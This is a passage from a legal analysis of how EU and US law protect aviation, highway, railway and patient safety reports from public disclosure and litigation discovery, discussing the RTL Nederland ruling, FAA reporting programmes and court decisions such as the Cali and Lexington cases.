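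The government had already told parliament that the Ukrainian reports in the database from spring 2014 described routine events such as bird strikes, lasers and jammed suitcases, unconnected to MH17. *Meldingen in het veiligheidssysteem Eccairs over het luchtruim boven Oekraïne* (Omtzigt, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2024), a set of parliamentary questions with the minister's answers, quotes that statement. RTL could not check it. A district court rejected RTL's claim in 2019 without reading the reports, and the Council of State, which heard the appeal, asked the EU's highest court to interpret Article 15.

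The dispute was partly about what Article 15(1) means by "appropriate confidentiality", which RTL argued fell short of total secrecy. RTL also argued that only "sensitive" information needed protection, and that the government could release anonymised reports.

In *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (Case C-451/22, 18 January 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading. It held that confidentiality covers all the information national authorities hold about a reported event, in any form, including their own evaluations and analyses as well as the original report. "Appropriate" describes the steps authorities take to guard the information, not the amount they must keep secret. Neither the public nor the press has a right to any of it, and a national law that imposes complete secrecy is compatible with the regulation.

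The Court accepted that this limits the freedom of expression and information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Such a limit must have a clear basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Court found Article 15 clear enough and thought it left the essence of the right intact because journalists could still seek the same information elsewhere. It also accepted that aviation safety was a legitimate aim and that confidentiality helped maintain the trust of the people who report.

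The judges assessed proportionality by looking at how information can still be disclosed. States can publish anonymised reports, and a court or authority can release records under the 2010 regulation on accident investigations. Investigators can inform victims' families and must publish a final report. The judges concluded that the EU had struck a fair balance, because secrecy was strict but authorities and courts could lift it on their own initiative.

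That reasoning is weakest when the public wants to know what the government itself had been told. The reports are the best record of that, and other sources may not replace them. The authorities who can choose to publish may also be the ones whose conduct is in question. A minister told parliament that even the Dutch Safety Board's published 2015 report on the MH17 crash mentions no ECCAIRS reports because they are confidential.

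Collins had recommended the same result, but with different reasoning. He did not think it credible that a media company could contribute "in any meaningful way" to aviation safety by publishing such reports. The Court did not repeat this claim, which seems too strong, since public pressure can make an airline or a regulator fix a known hazard. Collins put more weight on incentives, predicting that disclosure on request would lead to fewer and less complete reports. He offered little evidence for this beyond what governments and others had said when the EU was drafting the law. He also considered the Charter's separate right of access to EU documents, since the repository is an EU database, and found the restriction justified under that right too. The Court decided the case on freedom of expression and information alone.

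Collins and the Court also disagreed about the 2010 regulation. Collins noted that everyone at the hearing had treated it as irrelevant to RTL's request, and he did not rely on it to justify the secrecy. The Court drew on it for two of the three ways information could still become public.

The Council of State followed the Court on 12 February 2025. *Brief Kamervragen van de leden Omtzigt en Postma* (2025), a memo from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, explains that the ruling also covered a request by another broadcaster, AVROTROS, for research on flight safety at Schiphol airport. In both cases the Council of State held that the Aviation Act's disclosure rules applied instead of the freedom-of-information law.

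Members of parliament got slightly more access than the journalists. In 2024 the minister had refused to show members the reports, even in confidence, while the case was pending. *Veiligheidswaarschuwingen boven het luchtruim van Oekraïne voor 17 juli 2014* (Omtzigt, Postma and Tieman, 2025), by two members of parliament and a new minister, records that the new minister let members read an edited, anonymous description of the reports in confidence from 26 August 2025 until 1 February 2026. The ministry had warned in its memo that even anonymised originals would probably reveal the flight, the airline and the reporter. The minister also declined to say whether the Dutch airline KLM had filed any reports about eastern Ukraine, and said the reports would never become public.

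### The five-party test

The crew that narrowly missed the mountain would have the most protection from the journalist. After *RTL Nederland*, national authorities do not have to give a journalist any part of the crew's report, although the state may decide to publish an anonymised version and the journalist can still ask the crew what happened.

The airline already has the report and probably knows who wrote it. It is not allowed to punish the crew for what the report contains unless they committed wilful misconduct or showed the serious disregard described in Article 16(10). If it punishes them anyway, they can complain to the national body, provided their country has appointed one.

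The regulator can read the report with the names removed, though it could probably work them out. It cannot start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from the report. If it also has radar data, it can take action against the crew's licences, but it cannot use the report against them.

The outcome would be less certain for the family of a passenger killed in a later crash. Article 15 gives the airline and the authority a strong reason to refuse them the records, but the regulation does not mention civil discovery, and the protection in Article 16(7) applies in civil courts only where a state has extended it to them. If investigators had examined the near miss as a serious incident, a national court could weigh the family's need for the records against the harm to future investigations.

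The regulation limits prosecutors the least. National law determines whether the crew's mistake was a crime, and when the Commission last checked, most countries had no advance arrangement on handing over such reports.

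## What the FAA promises to those who report

The United States has no single law like Regulation 376/2014. The FAA runs several voluntary programmes, each with its own promise to the people or companies that report. Two statutes limit what the agency may then release to the public. Some of the promises are regulations, but others appear only in advisory circulars, which the FAA describes as guidance without the force of law.

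### Reports to NASA

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, flight attendants, drone operators and anyone else who notices a hazard can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes one such report. Its author, Gabriel Accascina, was flying in California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The controller had said to stay out of a restricted zone, but Accascina heard permission to enter and briefly clipped its corner. Nothing came of it, but the same confusion could recur in more dangerous conditions.

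In 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA promises not to use reports made to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are for information about accidents and criminal offences.

This use restriction does little for a pilot whose mistake a controller has already reported. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out a waiver of sanction for that pilot. The agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence. The FAA must not have found, in an enforcement action, that the pilot committed any other violation in the previous five years. The pilot must prove having sent NASA a written report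 within ten days of the violation, or of the date the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The proof is a strip at the top of the form with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back. A pilot who claims the waiver therefore has to tell the FAA about the report, but the FAA still cannot use its contents.

However, NASA leaves the names on reports of accidents and crimes when it forwards them. Accident reports go to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports go to the Justice Department and the FAA. NASA tells people not to send either kind to ASRS.

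### Why the FAA does not collect them itself

The FAA launched its own programme in spring 1975, but six months later it had received no reports, according to Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*. The main pilots' union told the agency that reports could not go to the FAA. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, however, the FAA quickly saw that its enforcement role would put people off. The dates partly support that version, because the FAA signed its agreement with NASA in August 1975, less than four months after the launch. NASA began running the system the following April.

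NASA has no power over a pilot's licence, and its ASRS analysts cannot work for the FAA or an airline. The FAA contributes funding and grants the immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the identification strip to the reporter, removes anything that could identify the people or companies involved, and destroys the original report. Some reports go into a public database, where the airport often appears as "ZZZ".

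Once NASA has destroyed the original report, no court order can make it produce the reporter's name. This protection therefore mostly doesn't depend on somebody obeying a rule or a judge interpreting it generously, as most protections in aviation law do. The FAA reports that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

Anonymity makes some safety problems harder to correct, though. NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything, so it sends alerts to those who can. In 2023 it warned the FAA about a holding pattern near Chicago, and the FAA found that its pilots' chart and its controllers' chart showed different directions. Alerts work well for errors like this, but less well when a pilot needs retraining or an airline has poor procedures, because the FAA does not know which pilot or airline to follow up with.

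When someone suggested that an independent body collect all voluntary reports, the FAA replied in *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) that dealing directly with an airline let the agency ask questions, agree on a correction and check whether it had worked.

### Reports to an airline's review committee

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) covers employees of airlines, repair stations and other companies that have signed an agreement with the FAA and, usually, a union. An employee reports to the company, and an event review committee decides what to do. The committee has one member each from management, the union and the FAA.

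The members look for an outcome that all of them can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree on a report about an apparent violation, or about someone's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA member decides whether to accept it. A pilot who uses ASAP is therefore confessing to the regulator, which pilots refused to do in 1975, but the pilot knows the terms in advance and a union representative takes part in the review.

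If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) lets the committee recommend training or counselling, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file. An employee who fails to complete the recommended training or counselling loses the protection. The company may not use the report to discipline anyone, although it can act on evidence it obtained independently.

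The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional conduct, with a narrow exception for captains who break a rule in an emergency. It must also reject reports of events outside the employee's job, and may reject reports that repeat a problem it has already tried to correct. The FAA calls five further grounds for rejection the "Big Five": apparent criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.

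How much protection an employee loses depends on why the report was rejected. If the reason is one of the Big Five, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence and pass it to the police, and the company can use it for discipline. If the pilot was merely reckless, the FAA can get the date, flight number and apparent violation from the committee and open an investigation, but it has to prove the case with other evidence. This applies the independent-source rule loosely, because the FAA might never have looked for that evidence without the report.

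A colleague named in a report also has less protection than in Europe, where Article 16 protects everyone the report mentions. The ASAP committee decides case by case whether to invite the colleague to file a separate report. If the colleague does not file one in time, the FAA member refers the possible violation for investigation.

In Section 320 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, Congress adjusted these terms so that an ASAP report is presumed to qualify until the committee, or its FAA member, decides otherwise. A rejected report loses both the promise of no enforcement and its protection from public release under 49 U.S.C. 40123.

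### Flight data and company confessions

Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline collects digital data from its ordinary flights, without anyone writing a report, and looks for trends such as frequent unstable approaches to a particular runway. Airlines and pilots' unions told the FAA that they would not continue with the program unless a regulation stopped the agency from using the data against them.

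Under 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA will not use FOQA data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The agency had first proposed to keep the right to use the data in "remedial" enforcement, but it dropped this from the final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). Under the final wording, a pilot who was reckless but did not mean to break a rule has more protection under FOQA than under ASAP.

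To qualify, an airline needs an FAA-approved plan that describes the data it will collect and how it will correct problems. The airline must give the FAA aggregate statistics and report each correction, but it doesn't have to hand over the records of individual flights. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline ignores a hazard that the data reveal. The rule then protects only the data collected before the withdrawal.

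Companies can also disclose their own violations under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP). The FAA forgoes enforcement if a company detects a violation, reports it and promptly corrects it to the agency's satisfaction. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) sets out a version for manufacturers and holders of design approvals. The FAA can accept a company's disclosure even after learning of the violation from an employee's ASAP report.

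This programme is easier to abuse than the others, because a company could keep disclosing the same violation instead of fixing it. In 2012 Congress told FAA inspectors to verify that airlines were correcting the underlying causes and that neither an inspector nor the airline had already found a violation with the same causes. A supervisor must also approve each disclosure.

### Two statutes against public release

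Exemption 3 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets an agency withhold records that another statute protects, and Congress has passed two such statutes for aviation safety reports.

The older statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, dates from 1996. Before then, airlines with FOQA programmes let FAA staff view data on their premises but not take any away, because the public could then have requested it from the FAA. The current text, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, forbids the FAA to disclose safety or security information provided voluntarily. It applies only if the FAA finds that disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with safety and security. The ban also binds other agencies and, since 2024, third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

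The FAA makes these findings under 14 CFR Part 193, usually for a whole programme at a time. It issued one order for ASAP and another for FOQA. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) covers an airline's data, its analyses and even the corrections it reports. Under Part 193 the FAA may still release:

- summaries without names, to explain a change in rules or policy
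- information needed to correct a hazard that continues uncorrected
- information for a criminal investigation or prosecution
- information about threats to civil aviation.

Part 193 does not protect the same facts if the FAA gets them from another source. It also does not limit enforcement, which depends on each programme's rules.

When the FAA proposed Part 193, some commenters argued that it should require companies to hand over the information. The FAA answered that companies under a duty to report tend to "report exactly what is required and nothing more". That is plausible, but the FAA's test for withholding information is generous to the industry. It reads "inhibit" to mean discourage rather than prevent, so it can withhold information that some companies would have supplied anyway. The FAA conceded that no truly objective standard was possible, but promised to use this power only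 when it saw no other way to get the information.

Congress passed the newer statute, 49 U.S.C. 44735, in 2012. It requires no findings and bars the FAA from releasing listed material under FOIA if somebody submitted it voluntarily. The list includes ASAP reports, FOQA data, observations from the Line Operations Safety Audit (another voluntary programme), and analyses based on any of these.

In May 2024 Congress extended section 44735 to material submitted for a safety management system, a company's formal process for finding and controlling hazards, "including a system required by regulation". Weeks earlier, the FAA had extended the requirement to have such a system to charter airlines, air-tour operators and some manufacturers, as AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS* (2024) describes. Section 44735 therefore now protects some information that companies must produce, whereas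 section 40123 still covers only information submitted voluntarily. The usual argument for secrecy, that the information would not exist without it, is weaker for mandatory systems. The FAA's remark about minimal compliance suggests a different argument, that companies may be franker in a mandatory system if the public cannot read the results.

Section 44735 does not cover information once the FAA has removed everything likely to identify the people or companies that submitted it. A journalist could therefore request an anonymised document from a mandatory safety management system, although another FOIA exemption might apply. Part 193 is stricter for ASAP and FOQA, because it generally allows the FAA to release only anonymised summaries and does not require it to release them. The 2024 amendments extended section 44735's ban on disclosure to other federal agencies that receive the material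 from the FAA, but did not limit the NTSB's power to investigate accidents.

### The update Congress ordered in 2024

Section 354 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency 180 days, until November 2024, to review and update Part 193 and to review section 44735. This was meant to ensure that both provisions protect information from ASAP, FOQA, line operations safety assessments, two programmes for FAA air traffic staff, and any other programmes the agency thought appropriate.

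The FAA does not appear to have updated Part 193 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*. In 2026 the text still named none of those programmes and did not reflect the new ban on disclosure by third parties in general. The FAA may have carried out the reviews without changing the text. The delay probably matters little for ASAP and FOQA, because separate orders already protected them.

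### One altitude mistake, two reports

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet, and the first officer sets 10,000 by mistake. The controller sees the aircraft go too low and reports it. No other aircraft is nearby. That evening the first officer files an ASAP report with the airline and an ASRS report with NASA.

The FAA already knows about the mistake, so it could open an investigation without either report. If the ASAP committee accepts the ASAP report, the FAA's member takes over any investigation the agency has begun. The first officer may have to do some training, and the FAA takes no further action. The ASRS report does not affect that outcome.

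If the first officer loses ASAP's protection, for instance by never completing the training, the FAA can use the controller's evidence to find a violation. The first officer can then show the stamped strip from NASA and, with no violations in the past five years, avoid a fine or suspension. An earlier mistake handled through ASAP would not count as a violation, because the FAA would have made no finding in an enforcement action.

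Both promises would protect the first officer much less if the early descent had been deliberate. The committee would have to reject the ASAP report, and the waiver would not apply. The FAA still could not use the text of either report, but it would hardly need to, because it has the controller's evidence. If the first officer had been drinking, the FAA could use the entire ASAP report as well.

The captain needs to file too, because the ASRS waiver protects only a person who has reported. If the aircraft had hit another, NASA would have forwarded the ASRS report with the first officer's name on it. ASAP has no automatic exclusion for accidents, so its committee could still have accepted the first officer's report.

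### The five-party test

If the United crew had made their mistake under today's rules, they could have filed both reports as well.

A journalist might find the ASRS report in NASA's database. It would mention the confusing chart but not name the crew. The FAA would refuse a request for the ASAP report. If the committee had rejected the ASAP report, section 40123 would no longer protect it, but section 44735 might still protect it because it has no matching exception.

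The FAA could correct the chart immediately. It could not punish the crew if the committee accepted their ASAP reports. Otherwise, it could find a violation but would probably have to waive the penalty.

When United joined ASAP, it would have agreed not to discipline the crew based on their report. The FAA's regulation on ASRS does not bind employers, but NASA would not tell the airline who had filed a report. A separate statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121, protects airline employees from retaliation for giving the government information about safety violations.

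Prosecutors can obtain a report most easily, because NASA and the ASAP committee both forward reports of apparent crimes, and Part 193 lets the FAA release protected information for a criminal investigation. The crew's best protection against prosecution is that an honest misreading of a chart is unlikely to look like a crime.

The family of a passenger killed on the TWA flight would get little from NASA, which would have destroyed the original report. The FAA would refuse a subpoena for the ASAP report unless it and the submitter both agreed to release it, or a court ordered it to. But United would have its own copy, since the FAA advises companies to keep ASAP information for at least two years. Section 40123 restricts disclosure by the FAA and those who receive information from it, and section 44735 restricts disclosure by federal agencies. Neither expressly allows an airline to withhold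 its own files from a plaintiff, so the family would ask a judge to order United to produce them.

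## How American courts treat transport safety data in lawsuits

A judge today would probably order United to produce its copy of the crew's ASAP report if the family of a TWA passenger asked for it. One federal judge recognised a privilege for such reports in 1997, but later courts have declined to follow that ruling, mainly because they think Congress should decide whether to create one. Congress has created a similar privilege for records of dangerous roads, and the litigation over it shows how much depends on the wording of the statute.

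### Why a ban on the agency does not cover the airline

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand any material that is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The party that has such material must produce it. Because sections 40123 and 44735 do not cover an airline's own copy of a safety report, the airline has to prove that some other rule makes that copy privileged.

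In *Earl et al v. The Boeing Company et al*, a lawsuit over the 737 MAX, the plaintiffs alleged that Boeing and Southwest Airlines had colluded to hide the aircraft's defects. Boeing had helped the NTSB with the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations of two crashes, and it blacked out related information. The statute on foreign investigations forbids disclosure by the NTSB and "any agency receiving information from the Board". Judge Mazzant (2021) held that a private company is not an agency and gave Boeing 21 days to produce what it had withheld.

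Boeing also relied on Annex 13, ICAO's annex on accident investigation. Judge Mazzant refused to consider it because ICAO's Council writes the annexes, the Senate has never ratified this one, and Congress has not passed a statute to give it effect. An airline that cited Annex 19 would presumably get the same answer. The NTSB had sent Boeing letters insisting on secrecy. Mazzant accepted that they put the company in a "precarious position", but they could not change the statute.

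No published ruling appears to address whether section 44735 blocks discovery from an airline. It probably does not, because its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars disclosure only "to the public" and works through an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to lawsuits between private parties.

### The Cali ruling

American Airlines flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995, killing 159 people. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for documents, American withheld 23 that came from its ASAP programme, which it had started with the FAA and its pilots' union the year before the crash.

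In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), Judge Marcus held that the self-critical analysis privilege did not protect ASAP reports, because it covers a company's in-house reviews and pilots wrote these reports for the FAA and the union as well. But he recognised a new privilege for ASAP material. Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows federal judges to do this, and the Supreme Court had used it a year earlier to protect conversations between psychotherapists and their patients.

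Marcus followed the Supreme Court's method in that case. He considered whether disclosure would discourage frank communication, how a privilege would benefit the public, how much useful evidence the courts would lose, and whether the states already recognised such a privilege. No court or legislature had done so, but he thought the other considerations favoured American. He reasoned that without a privilege, pilots might stop writing the reports, leaving plaintiffs with none to demand.

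Marcus had thin evidence for this. He relied mainly on statements from an American Airlines manager, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation and a manager at a pilots' association, who all predicted that reporting would suffer. He cited no figures on how pilots had behaved.

The plaintiffs made three replies:

- **Pilots would report anyway,** because ASAP could save them from punishment by the FAA. Marcus answered that pilots also used ASAP to report hazards that exposed them to no punishment. The reports American's pilots filed after the Cali crash were plainly of that kind.
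- **A court order could keep the reports sealed and remove the pilots' names.** He thought pilots would still write less candidly if they knew that the other side in a lawsuit could use their words.
- **Airlines could hide their knowledge of a hazard by recording it only in ASAP reports.** He considered this a legitimate concern, but assumed that regulators, controllers or the airline would record serious errors elsewhere, while nobody would record minor ones without ASAP.

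The last answer is the least convincing. A plaintiff often needs to prove that an airline knew about a danger before the accident, and a series of minor reports about the same approach could prove it. Marcus himself noted that earlier ASAP reports might reveal that American Airlines knew of navigational hazards around Cali, which could be vital to the plaintiffs' claim of wilful misconduct.

For that reason, the judge made the privilege qualified. The plaintiffs could overcome it with a "highly particularized" showing that they needed the documents and could not get the information elsewhere. The judge would then read the documents privately and weigh that need against the harm to the programme. He admitted that it is difficult to explain why you need a document you have never seen, and suggested that the plaintiffs set out their theory of the case, the evidence they already had and what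 they expected the reports to show. American Airlines could withhold the reports in the meantime.

### The Lexington ruling

The dispute over Comair's ASAP reports reached court ten years later, after the Lexington crash killed 49 people. According to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008), Southwest Airlines, a national pilots' union and the FAA filed briefs in support of Comair, warning that the court's ruling could undermine the reporting system.

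Comair admitted that Congress had not created a privilege for ASAP reports. It asked the court to read one into section 40123, arguing that the programme would otherwise "wither and die". Judge Karl Forester was not persuaded by this argument.

In February 2008 Forester upheld a magistrate judge's order to produce the reports. Nemsick explains that he told Comair and its supporters to take their policy argument to the FAA or Congress. Section 40123 required only that the reports be kept from the general public, which a confidentiality order would do, and the FAA's regulations expressly allowed disclosure when a court ordered it. Forester did not think the Cali decision was a reliable guide because it came before those regulations, which the FAA issued in 2001.

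He also refused to recognise a common-law privilege or to apply the self-critical analysis doctrine. He could cite a 2007 New York ruling about the Belle Harbor crash, in which the court held that ASAP reports failed the doctrine's test because they were not purely in-house and the FAA did not hold them in strict confidence.

Marcus and Forester drew opposite conclusions from the same statute. Marcus cited what became section 40123, which Congress had passed only months before the Cali ruling, as a sign that Congress valued confidential reporting. Forester treated it as the full extent of the protection Congress had chosen to give, which fits the text better. His point about the FAA's regulations is weaker, because a rule allowing the agency to obey a court order does not establish when a court should issue one.

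Comair handed over the reports in March 2008, according to AIN (2008). The FAA was still running ASAP under a new circular in 2020, although the head of the Air Line Pilots Association had warned that the ruling could destroy the programme across the country. The programme's survival does not show whether some pilots now write less in their reports.

### Rulings since Lexington

Colgan Air relied on the Cali ruling in 2013, in litigation over the February 2009 crash of one of its aircraft into a house in Clarence Center, New York. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person in the house. The plaintiffs demanded every ASAP report Colgan had received since 2005.

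The U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York ruled against Colgan in *In Re: Air Crash Near Clarence Center* (2013). The court noted that federal courts had not followed the Cali ruling, and it found the Lexington court's reasoning persuasive. It also noted that Congress had protected cockpit voice recordings by statute but not ASAP reports, and cited *University of Pennsylvania*, in which the Supreme Court had left such a choice to Congress. Colgan had to produce the ASAP reports, the records of its safety meetings and a 2007 audit by the Department of Defense.

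Section 44735 was then 21 months old, but the court discussed only section 40123. The newer statute would probably have hurt Colgan's case. In 2008 Forester had invited the industry to ask Congress for help. Congress returned to the subject in 2012 and again in 2024, and each time it limited release by federal agencies without mentioning discovery. Legislative silence can be hard to interpret because, as Mazzant noted in the Boeing case, Congress may have overlooked a question or failed to agree on an answer. But an airline would now find it harder to argue that Congress never considered the problem.

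All these decisions come from trial courts, so they do not bind other judges. An airline could still persuade a judge to follow Marcus, but it should not count on that when planning its reporting programme.

### Protective orders instead of privilege

Courts that refuse a privilege usually issue a protective order, which lets the parties and their lawyers see a document but restricts what they may do with it. A recent example concerns passenger lists rather than safety reports. Riavelette Gerard says she fell while leaving a small Cape Air aircraft on St Thomas in June 2024, after the airline had stowed her cane and an attendant refused to return it. She wanted the names of the six passengers who were not in her family, because they might have seen what happened.

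In *Riavelette Gerard v. Hyannis Air Services, Inc* (2026), Cape Air cited a federal regulation that lets airlines use certain passenger information only to notify families after a disaster. The judge, in the District Court of the Virgin Islands, held that the regulation created no special privilege and ordered the airline to supply the names. The parties may use them only in that lawsuit and must redact or seal any public filing that contains them. As in the Lexington case, the confidentiality rule affected how the airline had to produce the information but did not excuse it from doing so.

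Congress has enacted a similar arrangement for cockpit recordings. Under the U.S. Code, a court may allow discovery of an unpublished recording only if, among other conditions, a party needs it to receive a fair trial. The court must then issue a protective order limiting the recording's use to the case. Holland & Knight (2010) describe an order from that year that gave the parties raw cockpit audio on protective terms. The court called such audio "often the only piece of neutral evidence in an air crash case". An ASAP report is much harder to call neutral, because a pilot writes it afterwards and may hope to avoid punishment.

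A protective order mainly keeps a safety report from journalists. The plaintiff still gets the report and can use it to win damages from the airline, and the order gives the airline no privilege against a prosecutor who demands it. The report may also become public at trial, because courts generally hear evidence in public. Few cases get that far. Only one wrongful-death case from the Lexington crash went to trial, ending in a $7.1 million verdict, according to a biographical note on one of the plaintiffs' lawyers in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (Teich, 2023).

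Removing names from reports may be enough to reassure pilots but not airlines. A pilot whose name the court has removed has little reason to fear a lawsuit against the airline. The airline has more to lose, because a report can show that it knew about a hazard and did nothing. Marcus worried mostly about pilots' candour, but the greater danger may be that an airline stops asking for reports or investigates them less thoroughly.

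### A statute that does block discovery

Federal highway law protects the surveys of dangerous roads that states compile to get repair money. Lawyers still know the provision as 23 U.S.C. 409, but Congress renumbered it as section 407 in 2021. The 2021 instruction was to renumber section 409 "and" section 407, and the U.S. Code's *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023) reads "and" as "as". The Federal Highway Administration describes a parallel provision that protects data states gather for their highway safety reports.

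Congress amended the wording twice. In 1991 it added discovery, which the original version had left out. Some courts had also read the original version as protecting only material that an agency produced for the federal programme, not records it gathered from others, such as police reports of accidents. In 1995 Congress therefore changed "compiled" to "compiled or collected".

This amendment led to *Pierce County v. Guillen*. After Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died at an intersection in the county, her widower filed two lawsuits in Washington's state courts. In one, he sought accident records under the state's public disclosure law. In the other, he alleged that the county was negligent in failing to install proper traffic controls. The county relied on the federal statute in both cases.

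The state's highest court read the 1995 amendment as protecting any document collected for the federal programme, no matter who now held it. The court then struck the amendment down, reasoning that Congress had no valid reason to make state courts ignore routine local records just because an agency had also used them to apply for federal money.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered only the public-records action, because the negligence case was not yet final. Before deciding whether Congress had the power to pass the law, the Court had to choose among three readings of it.

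In *Pierce County v. Guillen*, the county argued that once the public works department had collected an accident report for its funding application, the statute protected every copy, including the sheriff's original. The family argued that the statute protected only documents created by the agency seeking the funding. The Justice Department proposed in its brief that protection depend on why each office had obtained its copy.

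| Document | County's reading | Family's reading | Federal government's reading, adopted by the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's original accident report, made for police work | Protected once public works collects a copy | Not protected | Not protected |
| Public works' copy, collected for the funding application | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Public works' own memo, written for the application | Protected | Protected | Protected |

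The Court began from the principle that privileges "impede the search for the truth", so judges should read them narrowly. The family's reading was the narrowest, but it would have made the 1995 amendment pointless. The county's reading was possible but broader than the words required. The government's reading gave the amendment some effect without hiding records that existed for other reasons, and the family's lawyers conceded that it was defensible.

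The justices then unanimously upheld the statute. They held that Congress could restrict evidence even in state courts under its power to regulate the channels of interstate commerce and protect its instrumentalities, which include roads. The Court thought Congress could reasonably believe that confidentiality would lead states to look for hazards more diligently, and it did not require proof that states had done so. If Congress wanted to protect aviation reports in state courts as well as federal ones, this case would be its best precedent.

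### How one copy can lose protection

Suppose a driver dies at a junction and a sheriff's deputy writes an accident report. The public works department requests a copy for its application to have the junction rebuilt under the federal programme. The driver's family can get the report from the sheriff but not from public works. Under the Court's reading, the public works copy is protected only if the department first obtained it for that programme, so a copy first obtained to answer a complaint, for example, would not be protected.

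Under the independent-source rule, courts can treat identical copies of a report differently depending on which office holds them. Plaintiffs therefore have to know which office to ask. The Guillen family's lawyers were careful to request the reports held by the sheriff and other law enforcement agencies.

The test is harder to apply when one database serves several purposes. The Washington State Patrol refused to give a man accident reports unless he agreed not to use them in a lawsuit, arguing that it had scanned the reports into a database and compiled them for federal highway safety reporting. According to Prison Legal News' *Plaintiff Entitled to Washington State Patrol's Electronic Accident Records*, a state trial court rejected that argument, holding that the Patrol's collection of the reports was unrelated to the federal programme.

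The transport department is in a stronger position. According to a digest from the National Academies Press, the law protects raw data the department holds, including accident reports and traffic counts, if it collected them for one of the purposes listed in the statute. Protection therefore depends more on why the department has a record than on what the record contains, and a department that cannot show a listed purpose may lose it.

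An aviation law with the same wording would protect an ASAP report about a missed altitude, but not the controller's report of the same event, because the controller would have written it anyway.

### The railway rule

The Federal Railroad Administration, which oversees railway safety, has tried to avoid these problems by regulation. In 2008 Congress told it to study whether courts should keep railways' risk analyses out of injury lawsuits. Congress authorised it to make a rule on the subject if that served the public interest, including the rights of people hurt in accidents.

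Mazzant found that courts do not let agencies create privileges without a very clear statement from Congress, and that the NTSB's general power to make regulations did not meet that standard. He contrasted that power with a statute that specifically ordered a transport security agency to prohibit the disclosure of sensitive information. Another court had accepted that agency's rules as a bar to discovery. The railway statute directly mentions discovery and admission into evidence, so a railway has a better argument than Boeing had.

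The resulting rules are in 49 CFR Part 270, for passenger railways, and Part 271, for the largest freight railways and others with poor safety records. They protect information that a railway has "compiled or collected" from both discovery and admission as evidence. The highway law covered discovery and collected information only after Congress amended it. The railway rules apply only to lawsuits for injury, death or property damage, so they do not stop prosecutors or regulators from using the information.

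The rules are also narrower than the highway law because they protect only information that a railway compiled or collected "solely" for its safety programme. They do not protect information that had a second purpose from the start or that another law requires the railway to collect. If a railway makes a list of dangerous crossings for the programme and later uses it for something else, the rules do not protect that other use.

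Protecting only documents made solely for the safety programme leaves injured people with the ordinary records they would have had without the programme, as the Supreme Court wanted in *Pierce County*. It also gives railways a reason to keep safety analysis out of the rest of their work, where it might be most useful. When a plaintiff challenges a document's protection, the railway has to show that it had no other reason for making the document.

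## How the US patient safety privilege works

Hospitals have persuaded Congress to keep their safety reports out of lawsuits, which airlines have never managed to do. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a privilege that applies in state and federal courts, in civil and criminal cases, and against freedom-of-information requests. To use it, a hospital or other health care provider works with a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that collects and analyses providers' safety reports. The privilege is broad, but it is often hard to tell which documents it covers.

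### Why Congress acted

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a non-profit body that advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. It cited studies suggesting that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. According to a court's summary, the report's main conclusion was that most errors come from faulty systems and conditions rather than reckless individuals (quoted in Faben, Melamed and Nankerville, *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All*, 2024). Hospitals could find such faults more easily by pooling their reports, since a single hospital might see a particular error only once in several years. But providers did not routinely share reports of serious errors because they feared "reprisal, shame, or litigation", as a hospital accreditor later put it.

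Most states already protected medical peer review, but the protections differed. The District of Columbia's statute does not cover criminal trials. Pennsylvania protects reports made under its mandatory reporting law only if the hospital prepared them "solely" to comply with that law. A hospital group that worked in several states could not promise its staff the same protection everywhere. Congress had passed a law on peer review in 1986 without creating a privilege, and The Federal Lawyer (2013) notes that some courts treated this as a decision to reject one.

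### The PSO and the hospital's evaluation system

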